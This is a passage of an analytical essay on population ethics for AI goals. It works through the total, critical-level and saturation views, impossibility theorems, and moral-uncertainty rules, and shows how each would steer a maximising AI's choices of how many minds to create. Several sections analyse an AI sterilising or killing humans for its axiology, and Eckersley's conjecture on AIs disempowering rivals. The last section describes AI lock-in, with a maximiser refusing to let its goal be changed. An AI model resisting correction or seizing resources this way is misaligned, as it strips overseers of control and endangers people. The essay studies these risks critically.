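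Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, is open to the same charge because it can require killing everyone to make room for happier beings. He imagines a paradise without suffering in which someone can kill all the inhabitants and replace them with a population whose total welfare is slightly greater. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right, while negative utilitarianism gives no reason to do it because there is no suffering to prevent. Knutsson concludes that the world destruction argument is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

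He is right that neither theory contains a rule against killing. He also claims that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and gives as examples putting down an injured animal and shooting an attacker. But the animal is suffering and the attacker is threatening others, while most of the people Smart's weapon would kill are doing neither. The comparison also doesn't defend either theory against a view that includes a right not to be killed.

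Knutsson also doubts that positive welfare exists. When he examines his own best experiences, he finds relief and the absence of trouble, but nothing above neutral. If the same is true of everyone, no life can have positive welfare, so even an AI with the total view would create nobody for their own sake.

An AI that aimed to minimise suffering would have reason to stay and expand even if all sentient life on Earth died. Knutsson notes that such life could evolve again, and that other civilisations might spread suffering through space. The AI might therefore use all its resources to fill the reachable universe with machines that watched for new life, without creating any minds.

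Human utilitarians sometimes answer such objections by saying that people do more good by developing a firm aversion to killing than by calculating case by case. Knutsson finds this inadequate, because killing everyone could still be the right act under utilitarianism.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism so that it doesn't require ending all sentient life. He replaces pleasure and pain with needs, including the need not to suffer and the need for autonomy. Killing people who want to live would presumably frustrate their need for autonomy, so his theory has a reason against killing them that the version Smart criticized lacked.

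### What could protect existing people

People's wish for descendants already counts in V, because it affects their welfare. If having no descendants would cost someone 5 units, that outweighs the expected misery of 5,000 descendants with the same one-in-a-million risk, which covers many generations of a small family. But Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁵ future biological lives would imply 10²⁹ miserable ones, too many for anyone's wish for grandchildren to outweigh in a sum. The wish protects people only if designers treat it as a limit on what the AI may do.

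Consent could provide such a limit. Shiffrin hesitates over creating people because they can't agree to exist, but people who already exist can refuse sterilisation or death. A rule that the AI may not harm anyone without their consent would therefore count against the second and third policies, but not the first.

A right not to be killed rules out only the third policy and, as under the total view, leaves the AI slower ways to end humanity. Adding a right to have children would stop the AI from sterilising people, but if it controlled all resources, it could more easily refuse to supply food or energy for anyone born after a certain date. It would only be declining to support new lives, but for parents this would be as effective as a ban. To keep refusing support distinct from preventing births, designers would have to give people their own resources and forbid the AI to take them back,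 even when people used them to have children.

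## Identical copies and the value of variety

The axiologies discussed so far differ on whether an AI should create 5,000 minds, one or none. But if an AI creates many minds for their own sake, none of them gives it a reason to make those minds different. On both the total view and a critical-level view, the AI finds the design that produces the most value from its resources and copies that design until the resources run out.

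The result is a *monoculture*, a future made almost entirely of identical copies of one or a few minds. If two designs were equally efficient, the AI could make both, but an exact tie is unlikely, and even a tiny difference would lead it to make only the more efficient one.

### The argument for a uniform world

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, calls this the monoculture problem. He gives a short proof of it in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of his work with Tarsney. He compares two worlds with populations of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, talents and interests. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life.

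The proof needs two principles. *Pareto* is the condition that making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. *Anonymity* is the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level.

Suppose that Variety contains three people, at levels 8, 9 and 10. Raising the first two to level 10, and changing nothing else about them, makes the world better by Pareto. Replacing all three people with copies of the one who started at level 10 still leaves three people at level 10, so by Anonymity the resulting world is exactly as good. The world with three copies is therefore better than Variety. The same argument works for a population of any size, as long as someone is worse off than the best-off person.

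The total, average and critical-level views accept both principles. So does a critical-range view, because when two populations are the same size, the one with more welfare is better at every level in the range.

Some person-affecting views avoid this conclusion by rejecting Anonymity. On Heyd's view, worlds that contain different people are incomparable, so neither Homogeneity nor Variety is better, and the AI could still choose the copies. To rank Variety higher, an axiology has to depend on something besides welfare levels.

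Another reply is that copies couldn't live as well as the original. If a good life requires real friendships, someone who remembers a friend who never existed is missing something important. The AI could avoid this problem by copying a whole town instead of one person. Each resident would then have real and varied company, but the future would still consist of a trillion copies of the same town.

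### Whether a second copy adds anything

Filling the cosmos with identical minds would be a poor choice even on the total view if those minds shared a single experience. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the claim that there are two *Duplication* and the claim that there is one *Unification*.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by considering someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. Unification implies that the copy would add no pain to the world. If the universe is infinite, chance has probably already produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so Unification would also imply that nobody can ever cause pain. Under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happens to enter a state that no other brain has ever had, and stop two minutes later.

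He also argues that Unification would undermine our reason for trusting measurements. In a universe that large, some observers will measure the temperature of space incorrectly. We can still trust our measurements because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. If Unification were true, each possible observation would happen only once, so correct readings would be no more common than mistaken ones.

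In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) takes the opposite side. He imagines that you and a duplicate exchange bodies bit by bit. No single exchange seems to move you, but by the end you seem to have swapped places. He concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

Duplication makes the number of minds depend on details of the hardware. Bostrom imagines splitting each wire of a computer that runs a mind lengthwise with a strip of insulation. This turns one computer into two, because each half could now respond separately to different inputs. He thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in. An AI with the total view would then have a reason to divide its circuits into the thinnest strands that still worked. Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable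 parts could produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85, so the AI would have to decide how much of its resources to devote to reliability.

Even if two copies have two experiences, these might not be worth twice as much as one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines 100 identical simulations of our world, whose owners are running out of money. The owners can shut down 99 and keep one, or take a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Either way, the expected number of surviving simulations is one, so the options are equally good on the total view. Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain, and suggests that extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives. A reader replied that the choice would matter less if another 50 copies were safe elsewhere, which fits this idea.

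### Boredom and the value of difference

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which MacAskill quotes in *The Saturation View: some responses*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom. It would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". He used the example to argue that leaving out one value could remove nearly everything worthwhile from the future.

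In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three features whose loss would matter most. But human boredom is selective. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, and as MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, summarises the essay, we don't want a new shade of pixels to make a video game count as a different game.

Unification alone would not prevent a monoculture. An AI that accepted both Unification and the total view would gain nothing from an exact copy, but it would get full value from a copy that saw a slightly different colour in the background. It would therefore make a vast number of nearly identical lives. To avoid this, an axiology has to measure how different two experiences are and assign little extra value to an experience that differs only trivially from another.

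Variety may have no value of its own. Varied societies learn more, and variety is a sensible precaution for people who don't know which lives are best, but neither reason would apply to an AI that had finished learning and was certain of its goal. MacAskill still thinks Homogeneity is missing something. He imagines a moment more wonderful than anything in human history that never happens because the AI repeats another, very slightly better moment instead. He also points out that the first creation of Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than any replica.

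MacAskill's most developed argument starts from a single life. Most people who could live for an extremely long time would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the best one endlessly, even if they could never get bored. He thinks this gives us some reason to want variety across lives as well.

Thornley objects that replacing Homogeneity with Variety makes somebody worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts such changes, and that someone who chooses a varied life also accepts some moments that are less than the best. But that person lives all of the varied life, whereas nobody in Variety lives everyone's life. MacAskill tries to address this difference by suggesting that the boundaries between people matter little morally, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks they do matter.

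### How the saturation view counts

MacAskill's alternative, the *saturation view*, measures how well a world covers the range of possible good experiences. Experiences belong to types, which might differ in emotion, sense, complexity and content. A map places similar types close together. An experience's type doesn't depend on how good it is.

Each experience adds *intensity* to its own point on the map and to nearby points, in proportion to its welfare. A function φ converts intensity into *illumination*. It always rises, but it rises more and more slowly and never exceeds 1. The value of a world is

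V = (sum of C × φ(P) over all points) − (sum of C × φ(N) over all points)

where P is the intensity from good experiences at a point, N is the intensity from bad ones, and C is the most that point can contribute. On a continuous map, integrals replace the sums.

MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid of cells, each of which can contribute at most 1. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and these affect only that cell. Each of the other eight types of experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and its neighbours, including diagonal ones, so a type in a corner reaches four cells and one in the middle of an edge reaches six. The function is φ(x) = x / (x + 1).

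Suppose experiences of one corner type have a total welfare of 8, those of the edge type beside it have 6, and those of another corner type have −4. The first corner type adds 2 to each of four cells, and the edge type adds 1 to each of six, including the same four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and contribute 0.75 each, and two have an intensity of 1 and contribute 0.5 each, so the good experiences are worth 4. The bad experiences put an intensity of 1 in each of four cells, which subtracts 2, so the world has a value of 2.

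A varied world can reach all nine cells, and its value can approach 9, but a monoculture can reach at most six, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains.

### What an AI with this goal would build

We can combine the grid with our model by treating each mind as one experience and assuming that all eight types have the same cost curve, 100 + w². For each type, the AI wants as much welfare as possible from the resources it uses, so it still makes minds at level 10, as on the total view. The difference is that it makes several kinds of mind:

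| Minds at level 10 | Resources used | Value with one edge type | Value with four edge types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 5.22 | 7.28 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 5.91 | 8.79 |
| 400 | 80,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.9993 | 8.9983 |

The first four minds, one of each edge type, provide 81% of the highest possible value. Doubling the full budget would add less than 0.001. An exact maximiser would still use the extra resources, because V never stops rising.

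It would make no minds of the four corner types, because the edge types illuminate the corners anyway and spread their welfare more evenly over the grid. So the saturation view can favour leaving out some kinds of experience if close substitutes exist. This is less of a problem in MacAskill's full version, which assumes that each experience reaches only a tiny part of the map.

The saturation view's ceiling on value makes an AI more cautious about gambles. An AI with the total view would give up a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as good and a 0.1% chance of nothing. After 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything at all would be about 2 in 10²². An AI with the saturation view, in a world worth 6 out of a possible 9, would refuse any gamble with less than a two-thirds chance of success if failure would leave nothing.

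Variety can also protect humans. In the earlier example, an AI with the total view would take the resources of all 100 people. If we add a tenth cell for a type of experience that only humans can have, an AI with the saturation view would support 97 of the people and take the resources of the other three. With twice the budget, it would support all 100.

This protection depends on how many similar people have already lived. If past human lives had put 10,000 units of welfare in the tenth cell, the AI in the first case would support none of the 100. The Egyptology objection to the average view applies here too, but only when past lives resemble present ones. MacAskill thinks it is much less troubling in that form. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer something new.

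He also expects that filling any part of the map would take an enormous number of copies. As an illustration, he suggests that it might take about 10³⁶ copies of one type to get halfway to its limit. A second copy would then add almost as much as the first, so the view barely supports Wei Dai's preference for saving one simulation for certain.

An AI with those numbers could still build a monoculture for a very long time. If φ has the same shape as in the grid, the AI would make about 4 × 10³⁵ copies of the most efficient mind before making any distant type that needed twice the resources for the same welfare. It would make types that needed a hundred times the resources only after the most efficient type had reached 90% of its limit.

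Whether the AI would run short of new things to build depends partly on what counts as one experience. MacAskill suggests the full map would need at least 10²⁴ cells. Filling each one halfway would take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. If each of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ possible human lives counted as one experience, the AI would run out of resources before getting that far. If each second of those lives counted separately, there would be more than 10⁶⁷ experiences, enough to fill nearly the whole map. In an infinite universe, other civilisations may have filled it already, and the AI would then have no reason to act without a special rule for tiny gains.

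Many of the minds might seem strange to us. MacAskill says that a future full of joyful and very different lives would still fall far short of the best one if all those lives were human in origin, because most possible kinds of experience may be alien or artificial.

### The space for barely good experiences

The saturation view avoids the repugnant conclusion only by assuming that barely good experiences can cover a limited part of the map. They occupy one cell in the grid, so even 10¹⁰⁰ of them are worth less than 1, while a varied world of excellent experiences can be worth nearly 9.

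The grid treats only experiences below 0.01 as barely good. Experiences at 0.011 can occupy the other eight cells, and enough of them would have a value as close to 9 as one liked, making them better than any given finite population of excellent experiences. Anyone who thinks 0.011 is also barely good still faces the repugnant conclusion, and raising the threshold creates the same problem for experiences just above the new one. The full version can make the change more gradual if an experience's reach grows with its welfare, but designers would have to decide how fast it grows.

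MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways. First, he argues that the range of welfare levels just above zero is very small, and that some kinds of experience don't exist in barely good forms. For example, he says a creative insight can't be almost neutral, though a bicycle ride can. Second, he argues that we should draw the map to fit our moral judgments, including the judgment that the repugnant conclusion is false.

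A reader of his follow-up objected that the number of distinct experiences might grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If so, 10²⁰ different lives, all barely worth living, could together be better than 10⁷ excellent ones. MacAskill's first defence works against this objection only if the differences between those lives are mostly trivial. It also works better for single experiences than for whole lives, since a life can contain great joy and great misery that almost cancel out. He prefers to count experiences, and accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a population of excellent ones.

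### Worlds with a great deal of suffering

MacAskill thinks very bad worlds are the strongest argument against his view. If φ applies to suffering as well as happiness, each additional case of a common kind of suffering counts for less than the one before. Suppose that experiences of one edge type in the grid already have a total welfare of −6,000. Adding ten more at −100 each lowers V by about 0.0009. If no good experience has reached the middle cell, adding a single experience at 0.001 raises V by about 0.0010. The AI would therefore create the ten terrible experiences if that were the only way to create the barely good one.

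Variety can make the problem worse. Suppose each life contains 10 units of happiness, divided among the four edge types, and 20 units of suffering, all of one corner type, so that everyone has a life at level −10. With enough such lives, the happiness is worth almost 9 and the suffering subtracts at most 4, so the AI would rather create them than create nobody. Designers could avoid this result by treating all suffering as a single type that affects the whole map, though additional suffering would still count for less and less. MacAskill suggests treating suffering this way for people who doubt that varied tortures are worse than repeated ones.

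A population ethics that caps the value of happiness could still add up suffering without limit. Because of that difference, an AI might use almost all its resources to guard against tiny chances of enormous suffering. Enough barely bad lives would also outweigh any number of blissful ones. A compromise is to cap suffering too, but at a level far above the cap on happiness, so that suffering counts for little in far fewer cases.

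MacAskill replies that any view with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem if it also maximises expected value. Suppose the AI thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain vast suffering. It is offered a gamble that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the AI will take the gamble. The fact that other views share this problem doesn't make it safer to give an AI the saturation view.

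### Who draws the map

MacAskill says that he chose the structure of the map to produce the verdicts he wanted. For now, he treats the types, distances and limits as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". This is less damaging because philosophers test every axiology against their judgments about cases, and someone has to choose the critical level too. But the saturation view requires far more choices, and someone can adjust each of them to avoid an unwelcome result. The fact that the view avoids the repugnant conclusion is therefore only weak evidence for it.

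Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, and it appeals to John Stuart Mill's defence of "experiments in living". On this account, nobody can say in advance what is worth wanting, because the people whose lives would show it haven't lived yet. The essay also cites Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict what we will only learn later.

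This is a good argument against fixing the map permanently, but it is less convincing as a complete account of why variety matters. If people had finished all their experiments and agreed on the best life, the essay's argument would give no reason to object to a universe of copies, yet many would still object. Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, but doesn't offer a ranking that an AI could maximise. It proposes protecting the conditions in which people develop freely and letting variety follow.

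The saturation view could conflict with that freedom. If most people chose similar lives, an AI that maximised V would have a reason to steer some of them towards unusual ones, or to create new minds to live the kinds of life nobody had chosen. It would also have a reason to seek differences that were easy to produce but that were wrongly shown as large on the map. If two slightly different versions of the same video game were far apart on the map, the AI could play both for ever and count the result as variety.

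## Goals that hedge between population views

Designers who distrust every population view might give the AI a mixture of several. A mixture can make each view's implications less extreme, but it can't remove every unwelcome implication, and some mixtures lead the AI to act almost exactly as it would under one of the views alone.

### The cycle behind the mere addition paradox

Arrhenius has proved a series of *impossibility theorems*, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet some list of plausible conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six of them. One of the simplest is a more careful version of the earlier step-by-step argument for the repugnant conclusion, a form of Parfit's *mere addition paradox*. It uses four conditions:

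- *Dominance addition*: if everyone becomes better off and extra people with good lives come to exist, the result is at least as good.
- *Inequality aversion*: lowering a few well-off people to some level is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the happier one is better.
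- *Quality*: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of barely good lives.

To keep the numbers small, suppose that ten people at welfare level 100 are the kind of population the quality condition describes, and that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely good.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | – | – |
| 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
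| 1,010 people at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| 1,010 people at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |
| 10 people at 100 | At least as good | Quality |

The first and last rows are the same population, so accepting every step would make that population better than itself. Every consistent ranking therefore rejects at least one step. The total view rejects the last step, while the average view and the critical-level view with a level of 10 reject the first.

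Allowing some populations to be incomparable doesn't fully avoid the argument. Thomas points out that it still works if dominance addition requires only that the larger population is not worse. Someone who accepts that weaker condition and the next two still has to give up quality.

Many philosophers reject dominance addition, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a theorem without it. He also replaces the repugnant conclusion with the harder-to-accept *very repugnant conclusion*. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, the terrible lives plus enough barely good lives would be better than the excellent ones. On the total view, for example, 1,000 people at welfare −100 and 102,000 at welfare 1 are better than ten at welfare 100.

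One condition of this theorem is that there is some number of terrible lives that is never better to add than any number of good lives. Critical-level views with a positive level violate this condition. Another condition is that a slight gain for one person can't outweigh giving enough other people excellent lives instead of barely good ones. Thomas finds a mistake in Arrhenius's proof and corrects it. The corrected conclusion is slightly weaker, but Thomas thinks it is nearly as repugnant.

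Several of the conditions are plausible only if small steps connect the best lives to the worst. Someone who thinks no number of minor pleasures could equal one great love can reject inequality aversion. But an AI with that belief would give up any number of minor pleasures for a tiny chance of one more great love.

### Whether an optimiser would ever face these choices

An AI that maximises V may never have to choose between such populations. All the populations in the table fit within the model's budget, and the total view ranks 1,010 people at level 3 above ten at level 100. But an AI with the total view would build neither, because 5,000 minds at level 10 are better than both. On this argument, a bad verdict does harm only if it concerns the best population the AI can reach, or one close to it. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* argues similarly that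 the paradoxes make no practical difference to climate policy if all axiologies agree about the available policies.

The argument weakens as the AI becomes more powerful, because the AI can create more kinds of populations and looks for the most extreme ones. If the minds it builds need very little overhead, the best option on the total view can be a huge population of barely happy minds, like the earlier example of 500,000 minds at level 1. Other agents can also force a bad choice on the AI, such as when it could prevent human births only by creating a miserable mind.

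The cycle causes a different problem for an AI that has no single V and judges each pair of outcomes separately. If it accepted all four conditions and made every change that seemed no worse, it could go from the ten people to the 1,010 and back again, using up resources each time.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019) applies these theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His examples include medical software that helps allocate doctors' time, autonomous weapons, and open-ended AI that acts without its designers' input.

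Learning the objective from people doesn't solve the problem, because their choices between pairs of outcomes reflect the same conflicting principles. Eckersley adds that some learning methods pool the preferences of people who already exist, which may commit the AI to a person-affecting view.

He proposes two alternatives. One is a *partial order*, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. He proves that an AI can avoid a cycle this way only if it leaves at least two of the steps open. The first three steps in the table together imply that the 1,010 people at level 3 are better than the ten at level 100, so an AI that settles those three can't leave the last step open. A critical range from 0 to 10 leaves only the first and last steps open.

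Arrhenius's 2011 theorem also covers incomplete rankings, so leaving comparisons open avoids contradicting his conditions outright but doesn't satisfy them all. In his earlier paper, he asked why populations should be incomparable if we can compare the welfare of the individuals in them.

Eckersley's other alternative is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. Every consistent ranking rejects at least one step of the cycle, so the probabilities of rejecting each step must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step must therefore be rejected with probability 1/n or more. For the four steps in the table, that is 25%.

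The AI still needs a way to act. Eckersley suggests it could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. It could also do nothing, do more research, or choose at random among options with enough support. He admits none of these is ideal. Asking for supervision works only while there are people able to supervise. A single random choice for the whole cosmos could still produce one supreme mind or an empty universe, but choosing separately for each star would roughly divide the stars among the views.

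He also conjectures that a powerful AI that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower other agents, while an AI with uncertain objectives will do so only if those agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That condition may often be met. The total view, the average view and most critical-level views all give the AI a use for every resource it can get, so people who wanted to keep the stars for themselves would threaten several of its possible objectives at once. Uncertainty among these views is therefore not a strong reason to expect restraint.

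Eckersley thinks it would currently be irresponsible to build in any of the conclusions that the theorems force us to choose between, because there is no consensus on which to accept. Knutsson (2024) rejects the usual view that population ethics is especially difficult, and believes philosophers have already published largely correct answers. If he is right, an AI could be certain of its population ethics without being mistaken. But its designers would have to know which answers were correct, and Knutsson's own answers are very different from the total view's.

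### How a 1% credence can decide the outcome

Another proposal is to treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. The AI scores each option on every view, weights each score by its *credence* in that view (how likely it thinks the view is to be correct), and chooses the option with the highest total, called its *expected moral value*. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as populations grow, the total and critical-level views come to determine the choice if the AI has any credence in them above zero, however low.

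Suppose that everyone is at level 10 and the AI can add one person at level 5. On the total view this is a gain of 5, whatever the size of the population. On the average view it is a loss of about 0.05 if there are 100 people, but only 0.000005 if there are a million. An AI with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view would add the person once there were about 100 people. Variable-value views, which Hurka and Ng designed as compromises, work the opposite way, resembling the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones.

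Suppose the AI in the earlier example with ten existing people has 99% credence in presentism, which counts only their welfare, and 1% in the total view. Both views place the same value on helping someone who already exists, so we can use the same unit of welfare for both.

For an existing person at level u, the next unit of resources adds about 1/(2u) of welfare. Using that unit to make new minds at level 10 adds 0.05, but this welfare counts only on the total view, so its expected value is 0.0005. The two are equal when u is 1,000. The AI therefore raises the ten people to level 1,000, if it can, and uses the rest to make new minds.

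| Budget | Level of the ten people | Their share of the budget | New minds at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 316 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | About 450,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1% | About 4.95 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.001% | About 5 billion |

If the AI had spent its whole budget of a billion units on the ten people, each could have reached level 10,000. The outcome therefore achieves 10% of the best possible score on presentism and 99% on the total view, even though the AI is almost sure that presentism is correct. Reducing its credence in the total view to one in a million would only delay the switch to new minds. The ten people would then stop at level 10 million, after using 10¹⁵ units. If the budget were 10²⁰, new minds would still get 99.999% of it.

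Greaves and Ord give more realistic examples. In one, present people give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years on average, with 7 billion people each century, a credence of about 1% in the total view justifies the sacrifice. In another, people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. A credence of about one in 100 million is enough to justify that sacrifice.

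These results need a common scale for the different views, and often there isn't an obvious one. Take four people with an average welfare of 50 and 16 people with an average welfare of 25. An AI with equal credence in the total and average views chooses the 16 if it uses the ordinary scores, but the four if it first multiplies the average view's scores by a million. The choice of a fixed scale affects only how large the populations must be before the total view prevails.

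The result can differ if the scale depends on the options. Suppose the AI scores the best available option on each view as 1 and an outcome with no welfare as 0. In the example with the ten people, it would give them everything, however large the budget. Greaves and Ord say that with such methods, whether the total view prevails in practice depends on the details.

The view that prevails may also have a critical level above zero. An AI that divides its credence among several critical-level views acts as if it held a single one, whose level is the weighted average of theirs. Suppose it has 1% credence in the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 9% in a view with a critical level of 10. Once its other views no longer matter, the combined level is 9, and the AI uses every million units for about 1,655 minds at level 22.5. If no life could exceed level 8, it would create nobody,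 because every life would fall below the combined level.

Greaves and Ord leave out incomplete rankings, which include critical ranges. They doubt that any other serious view would keep the total view from dominating as populations grow. But the simple procreation asymmetry, which counts the misery of new lives and ignores their happiness, could do so, because expected misery grows with the population too. Suppose each new mind has a small risk of a welfare of −1,000 instead of 10. An AI with 99% credence in this asymmetry and 1% in the total view would make such minds only if the risk were below about one in 10,000.

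Some readers may take all this as a reason to reject expected moral value, and Greaves and Ord don't think that would be unreasonable. A tiny credence that setting cats on fire is extremely good shouldn't determine what anyone does. But people sensibly insure their homes against unlikely fires, and Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total and critical-level views. This is a fair defence of making a small sacrifice to prevent extinction, but a much less convincing defence of an AI giving 99% of the cosmos to a view it thinks is almost certainly wrong.

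If the credences are fixed, expected moral value gives a fixed ranking of populations, so the impossibility theorems apply to it. Greaves and Ord show that however excellent a population is, expected moral value ranks it below some huge population of lives barely above the combined critical level.

### Parliaments and shares

A *moral parliament* is an imaginary assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to the AI's credence in it. If presentism has 99 delegates and the total view has one, a majority vote gives everything to the ten people. The delegates might instead bargain. One common rule raises each view's score to the power of the AI's credence in that view, then chooses the division that maximises the product of the results. The AI could also divide the resources among the views in proportion to its credence in each, without using a parliament.

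With a budget of a billion, these rules give the following results:

| Rule | Level of the ten people | New minds at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected moral value | 1,000 | About 4.95 million |
| Majority vote | 10,000 | 0 |
| Bargaining | About 9,910 | About 89,000 |
| Shares in proportion to credence | About 9,950 | 50,000 |

The AI could divide the resources between the two views without a common scale of value. The division can also work well by the standards of both views, because each extra unit helps the ten people less than the one before. If the AI divided the resources equally, the ten people would reach 71% of their highest possible level, and total welfare would be at least half its maximum. If the ten had no use for part of their share, the AI could use that part for new minds.

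This works only if what happens in one share has little effect on the outcome's value under the views assigned to the others. Suppose the AI starts with an empty universe and a million units of resources, and divides them equally between the total and average views. The total view's half supports 2,500 minds at level 10, and the average view's half supports one mind at level 707. The average over all of them is 10.3, about 1% of what the AI could have reached by using all the resources to maximize the average. An AI that gave a share to the procreation asymmetry would have a similar problem, because leaving that share empty would do nothing about misery elsewhere.

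Eckersley objects that a parliament has to decide how to trade one good against another, and that it doesn't escape the impossibility theorems. He is right that the delegates' agreements would still violate some of the theorems' conditions. But people who disagree about ethics would often rather accept a compromise that gives each of them something than adopt a single theory that one of them is sure is right.

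### Value functions with a ceiling

Designers could also cap how much population size contributes to value. A variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly towards a limit. If the function is N / (N + 100), a population with average welfare of 0.01 is always worth less than 0.01, however large it is, so the view avoids the repugnant conclusion.

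With this function, the AI makes 98 minds at about level 100 on the usual budget of a million, and 100 minds at about level 3,160 on a budget of a billion. The extra resources go almost entirely into making the minds happier. The saturation view also has a ceiling, but it leads the AI to make several kinds of mind.

Greaves describes another bounded view, which the philosopher Theodore Sider devised as a counterexample rather than a serious proposal. It ranks people from best off to worst off and gives each person less weight than the one before. Adding a happy person never makes things worse, and the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. But the view favours inequality. If each person's weight is 90% of the previous one's, the AI makes 36 minds, with the happiest at level 435 and each one after that 10% lower, down to level 11.

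Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, argue that variable-value views, which were meant to avoid the total view's repugnant implications, have implications that critics of the total view should also find repugnant. Their argument assumes that adding happy people is an improvement in at least some cases, and relies on plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well they live.

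The model shows why a ceiling is hard to set. With the function N / (N + 100), a population of 10,000 has 99% of the maximum value possible at its average welfare, so adding more people increases the value very little. If we replace 100 with a million to give additional people more weight, an AI with the usual budget makes 4,975 minds at welfare level 10.05, almost exactly what it would make on the total view.

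## Which of these futures could be undone

Designers who doubt every population ethics, and every mixture of them, might still let an AI act on one if somebody could correct the result later. Four obstacles could prevent a correction: the agent in control may refuse to change its goal, the resources may be gone or out of reach, people may have died, and there may be new minds whose lives a correction would end. Each obstacle can occur without the others. For example, an AI might be willing to change its goal after it has used up a galaxy, or it might never allow a change even though the galaxy it controls is untouched.

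### When the agent in control won't change its goal

Rulers have never managed to fix the future for long, partly because they die and can't choose what their successors will want. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove both limits. He takes one method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A government that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely would train an AI to understand and enforce it, and give that AI control of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. It would periodically load the original copy to check that the working versions hadn't drifted from their purpose.

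An AI with a fixed axiology could use the same routine on itself, with V in place of the constitution. Nothing physical would stop it from editing V, but almost any edit would make the future worse by V's standard. An exact maximiser with the total view would refuse to hand the model's budget to a successor with a critical level of 10, because total welfare would fall from 50,000 to about 35,400, a loss of 29%. It would also refuse a successor that cared only about ten existing people, because the loss would be 94%.

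The definition of lock-in used by Finnveden and his co-authors covers this case. They count a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run. This applies even when rulers could change course but won't, which MacAskill regards as one of the central cases.

He also describes how temporary power could become permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. After 27 such steps, it would pass a billion years. The government has about a 76% chance of getting that far if each step has a 1% chance of failing, but only about a 6% chance if each step has a 10% chance of failing. So the argument works only if failures become rare. MacAskill gives some reasons to expect this: a society that had already invented everything would face no upheavals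 from new technology, its leaders would make fewer mistakes, and a single world power would have no rivals.

Lock-in can also happen without a single world power. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart and a defender could surround itself with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Several AIs with different axiologies could then each keep the stars they claimed first, and none could correct what the others did with theirs. This is speculation about weapons that nobody has built, and on Earth every such advantage for defenders has so far been temporary.

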